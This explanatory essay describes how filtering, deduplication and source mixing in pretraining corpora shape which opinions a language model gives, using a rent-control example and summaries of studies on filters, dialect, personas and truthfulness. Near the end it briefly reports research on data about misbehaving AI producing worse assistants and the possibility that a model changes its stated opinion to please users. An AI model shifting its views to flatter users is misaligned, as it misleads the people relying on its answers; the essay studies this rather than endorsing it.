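OpenAI used a classifier of this kind for GPT-3, and Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They collected 240 million words of reference text, split equally among Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, and 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl pages. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two by the words and short phrases on a page. It gives each word or phrase a weight, positive if it is more typical of the reference text and negative if more typical of ordinary pages.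 To score a page, it adds up the weights and converts the total, z, into the probability that the page is reference text, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a housing institute's report on rent control uses words like "legislation" and "percent" and gets a total of 1.5, for a score of 0.82. A tenant's post about the same law uses "I", "my landlord" and "gonna" and gets a total of −1, for a score of 0.27. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so the post would be less likely to be included than the report. The classifier measures how closely a page resembles the reference text and does not assess whether the page is right or which side it takes. It favours the report's viewpoint only because the two pages are written in different styles.

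### Whose writing passes

Gururangan and colleagues applied the rebuilt filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers to find out whose writing scores well. School papers are useful for this because they belong to a single genre and researchers can match each paper's address to census data.

An article's subject had a large effect on its score. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

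Papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small when the researchers controlled for the others. Scores rose by one point on average when home values doubled, or when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 percentage points. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. Papers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but those counties tend to be urban, so this doesn't show that the filter responds to politics itself.

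The same filter failed to separate reliable from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference, which suggests that a fabricated story written in newspaper style can pass the filter as easily as a real one.

Lucy and colleagues extended this work from school newspapers to 10.3 million websites. They chose sites with an "about" page, which let them identify the owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters, six that measured quality and four that detected English, on another page from each site. For each filter, they examined which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10 percent, and which would be lost if the developer removed the bottom 10 percent. A filter that was neutral between groups would keep or remove about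 10 percent of each.

The results depended heavily on the reference text. With the GPT-3 mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, 27 percent of pages from news and media sites and 38 percent of pages by self-described correspondents ranked in the top tenth, while 24 percent of estate agents' pages ranked in the bottom tenth. With Wikipedia alone, pages from universities and research sites were the most likely to rank in the top tenth, and 26 percent did.

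These differences could change the balance on rent control, since journalists and estate agents may well see it differently. However, an estate agent's website consists largely of property listings, which contain no arguments about rent control, so removing them wouldn't affect the balance. Lucy and colleagues measured whose pages a filter removes, but not which opinions are removed with them.

Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages on every filter, although the researchers had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. For example, a set of rules designed for Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations' pages. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. So filters don't uniformly favour the powerful, although pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored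 slightly higher on most of the quality filters.

### Dialect

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 open training corpora. This variety made up 0.18 percent of documents in the least filtered corpus and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb.

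The clearest evidence that filtering contributes to the imbalance comes from C4, a corpus that exists in two versions, with and without filtering by a list of banned words. The filter reduced the whole corpus by about 8 percent, from 395 to 365 million documents, but reduced the documents labelled African American Language by 37 percent, from 447,032 to 280,604.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. This result is less certain because the classifier that found the texts is unreliable. Three speakers of the dialect read a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts that the classifier was only just confident about, but in only 23 percent of those it was most confident about.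 Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a good filter should remove. The pages also differed in length, which could have affected the result. The African American Language pages averaged about 510 words and the comparison pages 785, and Lucy and colleagues found that longer pages score higher on most filters.

The African American Language that remains after filtering may also misrepresent its speakers. About 12 percent of the documents labelled as the dialect in the filtered C4 shared substantial text with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which the readers found features of the dialect, they judged 51 percent unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were marketing by companies imitating the dialect.

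Most speakers of a dialect also write in standard English, so losing these pages would shift the balance of opinion only if people express different views in the dialect than they do elsewhere. None of these studies tested whether they do.

### The case for not filtering

Filtering may be temporary. Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half the tokens, and the strictest, a standard recipe called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version and measured how well the models predicted new text.

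Small models did better when trained on filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, probably because a scrambled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words are related.

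The test texts came from a filtered web corpus, FineWeb-Edu and a set of artificial textbooks. The unfiltered pages therefore helped models predict even the sort of polished writing that filters select.

Developers are unlikely to drop their filters soon. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would produce a better model than filtered text only with about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest training runs. With less computing power, developers have to choose which part of the web to use, and filters help them do so.

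They also did not measure the balance of opinions. Dropping the filters would bring back the tenant's post and the estate agent's website along with the spam, but not text that people never published or that the crawler never reached. An unfiltered corpus would therefore still have the imbalances from the earlier steps.

### Copies, repeats and distinct arguments

Popular text appears on the web many times. News agencies sell one report to hundreds of papers, and websites copy each other. Developers usually delete near-copies, which changes the number of documents on each side of a dispute.

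Penedo and colleagues use a common method called MinHash to find copies. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 14 groups of eight short codes from them. Similar documents tend to get the same codes, and two documents count as copies if all eight codes match in at least one group. If s is the fraction of the two documents' distinct sequences that appear in both, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This is over 99.9 percent when s is 0.9, 77 percent when s is 0.75, and 5 percent when s is 0.5. The method therefore removes reprints and lightly edited versions but keeps thorough rewrites.

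Suppose a landlords' association issues a press release against rent control and 60 local papers print it unchanged, while 40 tenants each write their own account of why they need rent control. Opponents have 60 percent of the documents. Deduplication reduces the 60 copies to one, which leaves opponents with one document out of 41, or about 2 percent. If a journalist at each paper had rewritten the release from scratch, deduplication would have kept all 60 versions and opponents would still have 60 percent.

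Counting distinct arguments gives another result. The press release might argue that a cap discourages building and that it leads landlords to neglect repairs. The 40 tenants might all argue that rising rents force families to move. Tenants would then have 98 percent of the documents after deduplication but only one of the three arguments. Deduplication software compares wording, so it cannot detect when differently worded documents make the same argument.

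Developers sometimes put back some of the duplicates they removed. Penedo and colleagues record how many copies each document had, then repeat some documents based on that number and on signs of quality. This further improved the models in their tests, which suggests that how often people copied a text is related to its value for training.

Whole datasets can be repeated too, usually because a developer considers them especially good. In one of the open mixtures that Deas and colleagues examined, made for the model OLMo 2, 96 percent of the documents come from Common Crawl, and all other sources, from encyclopedias to scientific papers, share the remaining 4 percent. Repetition raises a small source's mixing ratio, the fraction of the training text that comes from it. For example, an encyclopedia of 5 billion tokens makes up 0.5 percent of a corpus of 1,000 billion. If training includes it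 four times and everything else once, its share rises to 20 out of 1,015 billion, or about 2 percent. This increases the weight of the views common in that encyclopedia almost fourfold.

### Over-represented relative to what?

All these steps change a viewpoint's share of the corpus, but judging whether that share is too high or too low requires a baseline. The studies above use different baselines, often without discussing the choice. Deas and colleagues compare the share of African American Language with the makeup of the US population. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare Common Crawl with the million most visited websites, a baseline closer to readership. They find too little adult content and too many German pages by that standard. Gururangan and colleagues use accuracy as the baseline when they test whether a filter favours reliable news.

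The same corpus can fail in opposite directions. Suppose half the pages that take a side on rent control oppose it. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Share opposing rent control | Opposition in the corpus, at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Population: what residents think | 35% | Over-represented |
| Readership: visits to pages taking a side | 60% | Under-represented |
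| Expert opinion: what economists think | 80% | Under-represented |
| Accuracy: what the evidence shows | No figure | Applies only to factual claims in the debate |

A tenants' group could truthfully complain that the corpus exaggerates opposition, and an economist that it understates opposition, even though the two would agree about every page in it.

The right baseline depends on the question. For a factual claim it is accuracy, with expert opinion as a reasonable substitute while the evidence is incomplete. Web text may be fairly accurate on settled facts. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in every subject. Web text is probably less accurate on disputed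 facts, because people rarely have a reason to deny the answer to an exam question.

Economists have no special authority on questions of value, so a population's views are a more natural baseline. But someone still has to choose the population, and a city's tenants, its voters and the world's English speakers would give different answers. Readership measures what people already see, so it is a poor baseline for anyone who thinks popular sites are slanted.

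Predicting what a model will say doesn't require any of these baselines, because the amount of training text on each side is the same whatever the public or the economists think. The tenants' group and the economist could disagree about whether the corpus is fair and still expect the same answers from a model trained on it.

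## Why a model of many writers gives more than one opinion

If 70 percent of a model's training text on rent control supports a cap, the model may still support the cap almost every time in one context and oppose it almost every time in another. This happens because of how pretraining scores the model's predictions, how the context changes those predictions, and how the software picks words from them.

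### What the training loss rewards

During pretraining, the training procedure computes a penalty, called the loss, for each prediction. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

Suppose "Should the city cap rents?" appears in 100 documents, followed by "yes" in 70 and "no" in 30, and nothing else in the text helps to tell them apart. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

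L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. If the model gives each answer 50 percent, the loss is 0.69. If it gives "yes" 99 percent, the loss rises to 1.39, because the loss on the 30 documents that continue with "no" is so high. Training therefore pushes the model towards the split in the corpus.

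If 70 percent of the answers in a corpus were "yes" and training only counted correct guesses, always guessing "yes" would score 70 percent, while guessing in proportion to the corpus would score 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²). A model would therefore do better by settling on one answer. The loss that developers actually use removes that advantage. It also scores every document separately, so the model isn't penalised for making contradictory predictions in different documents. *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by a writer known as janus, describes the resulting model as optimised to be realistic rather than correct. A realistic model has to predict what people write even when they are wrong.

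There is good evidence that base models learn probabilities of this kind. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether a model that gave its most common answer 70 percent of the time was right on about 70 percent of such questions. Nearly all the base models met this standard when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. The researchers argue that a model that was right only 60 percent of the time at that level of confidence could reduce its loss by becoming less confident, and that pretraining would probably have already made such an easy improvement.

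The experiments used trivia and mathematics questions that had right answers, so they do not show directly that a base model reproduces the split of opinion on rent control. The match also often broke down when models reasoned at length before answering, and after post-training, which tended to make them overconfident. A chatbot's probabilities may therefore differ noticeably from the share of each opinion in its pretraining data.

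### A mixture of sources

In a real corpus, the surrounding text usually does help to tell the documents apart. A landlords' newsletter and a tenants' forum use different words long before either of them reaches the question. One formula describes how a model that had learned its corpus perfectly would use this information:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₛ p(s | prompt) · p(answer | s, prompt)

Here s is a source, meaning a writer, outlet or type of document whose texts share features and tend to make the same claims. The factor p(s | prompt) is the probability that text like the prompt comes from source s. It depends on how much of the relevant text the source supplies and how typical the prompt's wording is of that source. The factor p(answer | s, prompt) is how often the source gives that answer after such a prompt. The sum Σₛ adds these products over all sources.

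The formula is an ordinary rule of probability. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of it to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples. That version has hidden "concepts" behind documents instead of sources.

In this invented example, all the text on whether a city should cap rents comes from three kinds of source. The party in question opposes the cap, and the cue is the phrase "property rights".

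| Source | Share of the text | Says "yes" to the cap | Texts with the cue | Share of all texts with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 70% | 90% | 10% | 29% |
| Party outlets | 20% | 10% | 80% | 67% |
| Forums | 10% | 50% | 10% | 4% |

A neutral prompt doesn't indicate the source, so the model weights each source by its share in the second column. The probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 70 percent.

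Now the user mentions property rights before asking. Newspaper texts with the phrase make up 7 percent of all the text (0.7 × 0.1), party texts with it 16 percent (0.2 × 0.8), and forum texts with it 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). These add up to 24 percent, two thirds of which comes from party outlets. With the shares in the last column, the probability of "yes" falls to 35 percent. This assumes that, within each source, texts with the phrase support the cap as often as texts without it. If newspaper articles that mention property rights support the cap less often than other newspaper articles, the probability would fall further.

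Suppose the developer collects a different corpus, in which newspapers supply 50 percent of the text, party outlets 40 percent and forums 10 percent. The opinions within each source are the same as before. The model now answers "yes" to the neutral prompt 54 percent of the time, and to the prompt with the cue about 22 percent of the time.

So the balance of the corpus sets the model's default answer, and cues linked to particular sources can reverse it. A phrase can do this only if it is more common in some sources than in others and those sources disagree with each other. If newspapers, party outlets and forums all supported the cap 70 percent of the time, the model's answer would stay the same even if it recognised the party's language perfectly. A corpus with a strong overall slant can also produce no reversals if supporters and opponents write in the same style and in the same places.

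Several cues together have a stronger effect than one. Each independent phrase that is eight times as common in party texts as elsewhere multiplies the odds that the text comes from a party outlet by eight. In the first corpus, those odds start at 1 to 4, then rise to 2 to 1 after one such phrase and 16 to 1 after a second. At 16 to 1, the probability of "yes" is about 14 percent, and further cues would bring it closer to the party's own figure of 10 percent. Similarly, Xie and colleagues proved that if the concept behind a prompt is distinct enough from the alternatives, adding more examples drives the probability of every other concept towards zero.

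Training rewards a model for recognising sources even though nobody labels them. On the first corpus, the lowest possible loss is 0.61 for a model with no clue to the source, but a model that could always identify the source would reach 0.36.

### How decoding hides the minority view

In the example, the probabilities of "yes" are 70 and 35 percent, so a user who sampled many answers would get a mixture in both cases. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so the user would instead get "yes" every time in the first case and "no" every time in the second, which looks like two firm, opposite opinions.

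Less extreme settings have a similar but weaker effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70 percent "yes" becomes 84 percent and a 35 percent "yes" becomes 22 percent. The minority answer appears less often, although the model's parameters have not changed.

Greedy decoding can also hide a change in the corpus. The second invented corpus contains twice as much party text as the first, yet greedy decoding still gives "yes" to the neutral prompt and "no" to the prompt with the cue. A researcher who recorded only those answers would conclude that the extra text had no effect. Sampling many answers would show the fall from 70 to 54 percent.

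With longer answers, greedy decoding can pick the less probable opinion. Suppose 70 percent of answers support the cap, with 25 percent beginning "Yes", 25 percent "Definitely" and 20 percent "Absolutely", while the other 30 percent oppose it and all begin "No". Greedy decoding picks "No" because it is the most probable first token. This is why Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning before counting them.

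### The disputed height of a mountain

The same mechanism applies to questions of fact, such as the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Some websites, including some government ones, list it as 1,622 metres, but a 2016 survey with satellite positioning equipment measured 1,611. The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* examines what several models had learned from this disagreement.

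The blogger gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, the start of a sentence about the mountain's height. Once the model had produced "1,", it gave "611" a probability of 75.29 percent and "622" a probability of 23.68 percent. All other continuations together had a probability of about 1 percent. With greedy decoding, the user would see only the correct height, with no sign that the model had also learned the outdated one.

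GPT-4o, a later model, assigned a probability of 99.3 percent to the correct height and 0.7 percent to the old one. Of 500 sampled answers, 494 were correct and 6 gave the old height. The blogger then put an irrelevant sentence about $1,622 in a bank account before the prompt. The probability of the old height rose to 67.9 percent, increasing its odds relative to the correct height about 300-fold.

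A simpler explanation for the bank balance's effect is that models often copy numbers and phrases already in the context. The balance probably did not suggest a source, since no type of writer is known for having $1,622. So the experiment is good evidence that a model can keep a minority answer at low probability and that a small change in context can bring it out, but weaker evidence for the part of the formula about sources. The blogger also had no access to the training data, so he or she could not compare the probabilities with the number of pages giving each height.

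Other models' answers changed with different prompts. The bank balance did not affect Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave 1,611 metres and described 1,622 as an older figure. But when the blogger asked it for a table of the highest point in each Australian state, it gave 1,622. A model can apparently identify a figure correctly as out of date and still use it in another answer.

### From sources to personas

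The invented corpus has three sources, while a real one has millions of writers, many of whom appear only once. A model cannot learn each writer separately from so little text. According to the persona account, it instead learns types of writer and infers from the context which type is writing.

Andreas demonstrated the idea with a small artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and listed ten statements that author believed. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without author labels.

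Articles sampled from the trained model often contradicted each other, but most were internally consistent. About 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the model produced A statements 89 percent of the time. The model had therefore learned to represent the type of author, and this representation affected the text it produced.

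Andreas also describes evidence from real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, whose writers also disagree with one another. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing its value changed the tone of the model's writing. Lin and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, to test two prompts that contained no information about the questions. A prompt saying that the answers came from a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent.

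*Simulators* distinguishes the trained model, which it calls the simulator, from the characters that appear in its text, which it calls simulacra. A character may have firm views, but the same model can produce another character with the opposite views. The essay compares the model to a politician with no convictions who can argue for either party.

Shanahan and colleagues added that a model keeps a range of characters in play and narrows it as the conversation continues, just as it keeps a range of possible objects in play in twenty questions. In the formula, this range is p(s | prompt), with s standing for a character instead of a source. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the context and makes some characters more likely than others, so a conversation that starts neutrally can settle into one side's arguments.

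The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues builds on all of this work. They say the general idea is not new, but they add recent evidence from inside large models. In one study they cite, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that promotes harmful behaviour and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. This suggests that the model reuses what it learned about characters during pretraining when it writes as an assistant.

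The amount of text about a type of character also seems to affect how a model behaves. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data and got a worse-behaved assistant. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made the assistant behave better. A character's resemblance to the assistant matters too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories whose characters behave in opposite ways took on the behaviour of the more assistant-like characters. The effect also appeared in base models that had only been shown a few examples of the persona to continue.

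### When a model can learn a truthful persona

If models learn types of writer, some of those types may be more accurate than others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that reliable sources, such as encyclopedias and established news outlets, share enough features for a model to group them together. The model could then give the accurate answer when the context suggests that group, even if a false answer is more common in the training data.

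They tested this on Alpaca, a small post-trained model, using TruthfulQA. A classifier that read the model's internal state after the question, but before it answered, could predict whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70 percent accuracy. They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions. On 164 questions about unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10 percent, and training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it.

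Part of that gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer to a TruthfulQA question. On a separate set of common misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent, so the evidence from this set is stronger that falsehood spreads between topics than that truth does.

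Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic to find out what in the training data makes such a persona possible. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one. For instance, the true meaning of "op" might be addition, so that op(3, 2) gives 5, and the false meaning subtraction, which gives 1. Every equation began with a label for its author.

In one version of the data, two authors were right at least 80 percent of the time on all four operations, and a third was nearly always wrong. In the other, each of these three authors was right about two operations and wrong about the other two, with little overlap between them. Both versions contained true equations for every operation, but only in the first did the same authors tend to be right about everything.

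The researchers then added four new authors and showed the model their work on only three of the operations. One of the four was right on all three. With the first version of the data, the model predicted that this author would also be right on the fourth. With the second version, it predicted a wrong answer, apparently because the earlier author who most resembled the new one had been wrong on that operation. The second version included correct answers for every operation, but no group of truthful authors for the model to connect them to.

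In a further test, classifiers applied to the model's internal state could recover both the true result and the false one, whichever author the model was imitating. Even for the most truthful author, they recovered the false result 79 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the result of an unrelated operation. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the author.

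If political text works the same way, a model can use a writer's opinion on one issue to predict their opinion on another only to the extent that those opinions tend to occur together. For example, if people who oppose rent control also tend to oppose higher property taxes, a remark about taxes helps the model predict the writer's view on rent control. The arithmetic experiments didn't test this extension, and they made the task easier than it is in real text by labelling every author. They therefore don't show how models handle more realistic training texts that conflict.

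### Where the account is contested

The mixture formula holds exactly only if the model has learned its corpus perfectly, which Xie and colleagues explicitly assume. The assumption matters because, in their experiments, larger models were better at picking up a task from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. A theory about the training text alone cannot explain that difference.

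A network also does not have to contain a list of sources or carry out the multiplication. One can describe almost any set of probabilities as a mixture after the fact, so a good fit to the formula is weak evidence about how the network works. It is more informative to change the model's internal state and see whether its text changes, as Andreas did with the encyclopedia, but such experiments cover only small models or narrow traits such as the tone of a review. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters.

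Some contradictions within a single text do not fit this account well. If a model imitates a mixture of consistent writers, each text it produces should be consistent, even if different texts disagree. Andreas quotes a text from a 2022 model in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her as a child. More recently, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model was trying to portray an assistant who is knowledgeable but also tends to say "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. That is possible, but the account is hard to disprove if it can also explain a contradiction within a single reply as the model playing a character badly.

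Researchers also disagree about whether personas fully explain a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues discuss one view in which the model itself is neutral and anything resembling a goal belongs to the character. In another view, post-training may add a mechanism that switches between characters to serve its own goal, such as keeping the user engaged. Such a model might change its opinion on rent control because agreeable replies earned higher scores in training. The balance of text in its corpus would then poorly predict when its opinion changes.

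## Which of two conflicting claims a model learns

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce conflicting claims in the proportions found in its corpus, but real models often depart from those proportions. To find out why, researchers need to know exactly what the training text contains, so the most informative experiments train models on mathematics problems or invented biographies. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

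### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

A true claim might have an advantage over a false one that is equally common. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

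In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next might make an unrelated mistake. In another, each type of problem had one false rule that produced all its errors. For example, every wrong solution that multiplied out brackets would turn a(b + c) into ab + c instead of ab + ac.

Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. This pairwise test exaggerates the preference when a problem has many wrong answers. Suppose there are ten wrong answers, and the model assigns a probability of 50 percent to the correct answer and 5 percent to each wrong one. The correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong one, but the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

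Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent. Since each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its corpus will score 50 percent, however many wrong answers are possible. A higher score means the model favours correct answers more than their frequency would predict.

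With random errors, models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent. In the pairwise test, the correct solution came out ahead in 87.4 percent of cases, which makes the lead over chance look about four times as large. The score was similar, at 59.4 percent, on a second corpus made with a different generator. Smaller models scored below 50 percent on the first corpus, but not necessarily because they preferred errors. They tend to give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, which lowers the score. Even on a related corpus with no errors, models with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64 percent.

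The advantage disappeared when the errors followed a consistent rule. The 86-million-parameter models scored 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length. In a later experiment, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored about 50 percent when the errors followed a consistent rule and 55 to 57 percent when the errors were random.

One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the solution correct. Correct answers scored 55.6 percent against this rule in the 86-million-parameter models and 62.6 percent in the smallest ones. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which consistent errors a model will learn as readily as the truth.

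Krestnikov withdrew his earlier claim that correct answers have an advantage because a model can store one set of true rules more compactly than a collection of unrelated errors. That claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, implies that a false rule should do worse against the truth if it takes longer to describe. When he varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, the score of correct answers did not rise as the number increased.

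Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared, the score fell to between 43 and 45 percent in the larger models. They may just have become less confident in the correct answer without preferring the false one. When the correct answer was compared with only the error that the digit selected, it still held about 65 percent of the probability.

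When the false rule was consistent, its frequency strongly affected which answer the model preferred. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent of pairs. Random errors had less influence. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct answer 36 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent that frequency alone would predict.

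Each side of a political dispute is more like a consistent rule than a set of random errors. Opponents of rent control repeat many of the same arguments, and so do supporters, so a model can learn to predict either side. If the mathematics result carries over, training doesn't automatically favor the side with better evidence, and the amount of text on each side matters more. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs is consistent with this. Krestnikov consistently replaced names throughout half the text, for instance changing every "France" to "Japan", and the models preferred the true paragraph in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. However, swapping names is different from presenting a rival political outlook, and no experiment in the paper involves questions of value.

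### Formal style and agreement with other texts

The two solutions to each mathematics problem looked alike apart from the error, but conflicting claims in ordinary text often come in different styles. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, covering date and place of birth, university, subject studied and employer. In one comparison, newspaper-style biographies gave one set and biographies written like novels gave the other. Each set appeared in five differently worded biographies, so neither style had more text.

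The researchers then trained LLaMA-2-7B, an already pretrained model, on these biographies. They tested it with pairs of short statements, such as "Olivia Hamilton worked for" followed by one employer or the other, and recorded which version the model gave a higher probability. Each style contained only one version of each detail, so this pairwise test does not have the problem that Krestnikov identified. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent.

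| First style compared with second | Statements where the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific reports and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Social media and novels | 50.2% |

The model favoured newspapers over novels for 80.1 percent of birth dates but only 55.0 percent of employers. Three other models, two of them Chinese models tested in Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media. In the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference.

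Li and colleagues repeated the test with statements written like a novel, to check whether the model had favoured newspapers because the original test statements were plain and factual. One new statement placed a person's birth "under the bright sky of" a city. The model still favoured the newspaper version over the novel version 64.8 percent of the time.

A better explanation may be that newspapers and scientific reports usually agree with other documents, while novels often don't. A model could learn during pretraining that other texts tend to confirm claims made in formal writing. To test this, the researchers invented newspapers that the model had no reason to trust or distrust. They divided the newspapers into groups A and B and began each biography with "According to" and a newspaper's name.

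For some people, the training data included biographies that named no source and mostly agreed with group A. Others had only two biographies, one from each group, which contradicted each other. After training on all the biographies together, the model favoured group A's version for these people too, although no other text supported it. The preference grew as a larger share of the unsourced biographies agreed with group A, and almost disappeared when they supported both groups equally.

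The same method could undo the preference for newspaper style. The model no longer preferred either style when the supporting biographies agreed equally often with newspapers and novels, and it favoured the novels when nine out of ten agreed with them. The preference therefore depends at least partly on which sources the rest of the text supports. However, these results come from further training on invented biographies, so they do not prove that the preference first arose this way during pretraining.

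Agreeing with most of the corpus also doesn't make a source accurate. If most documents repeat a mistake, the model will treat a source that repeats it as more reliable than one that corrects it.

Quality filters already keep more text from formal sources, and a similar effect on opinions would give those sources a second advantage. Suppose newspapers agree with other documents about election dates and the number of homes built, while a tenants' forum contains many unconfirmed claims. The model might then learn more from a newspaper article opposing rent control than from a forum post supporting it. Li and colleagues did not test this. Their result concerns details such as birthdays, and confirming some of a newspaper's facts provides weaker evidence about its values than about its other facts.

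### What source labels add

Li and colleagues named the newspaper at the start of each biography, but documents in ordinary pretraining often have no such label. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that models also rarely see several accounts of the same subject together, because they often train on one document at a time.

Even so, a model can learn from separate documents which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", written in a compressed form that began with one of two meaningless tags. Other documents contained questions and answers about xyz. The answers always agreed with the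 statements that had the first tag and always contradicted those that had the second.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new statements with the same tags but gave it no questions or answers to check them against. It later answered questions about people more accurately when the statements introducing them had the reliable tag. So the reliability of a source in earlier training affected how much the model learned from that source later. The effect was small, became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. In one test, the model learned more from statements with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

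Developers could label sources on a large scale by putting each document's web address before its text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this for the first 90 percent of pretraining, then left the addresses out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way performed as well on average as one trained normally on 50 percent more text.

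Users could also influence the model's answers by starting the prompt with an address, even one that added no information about the question. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9 percent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

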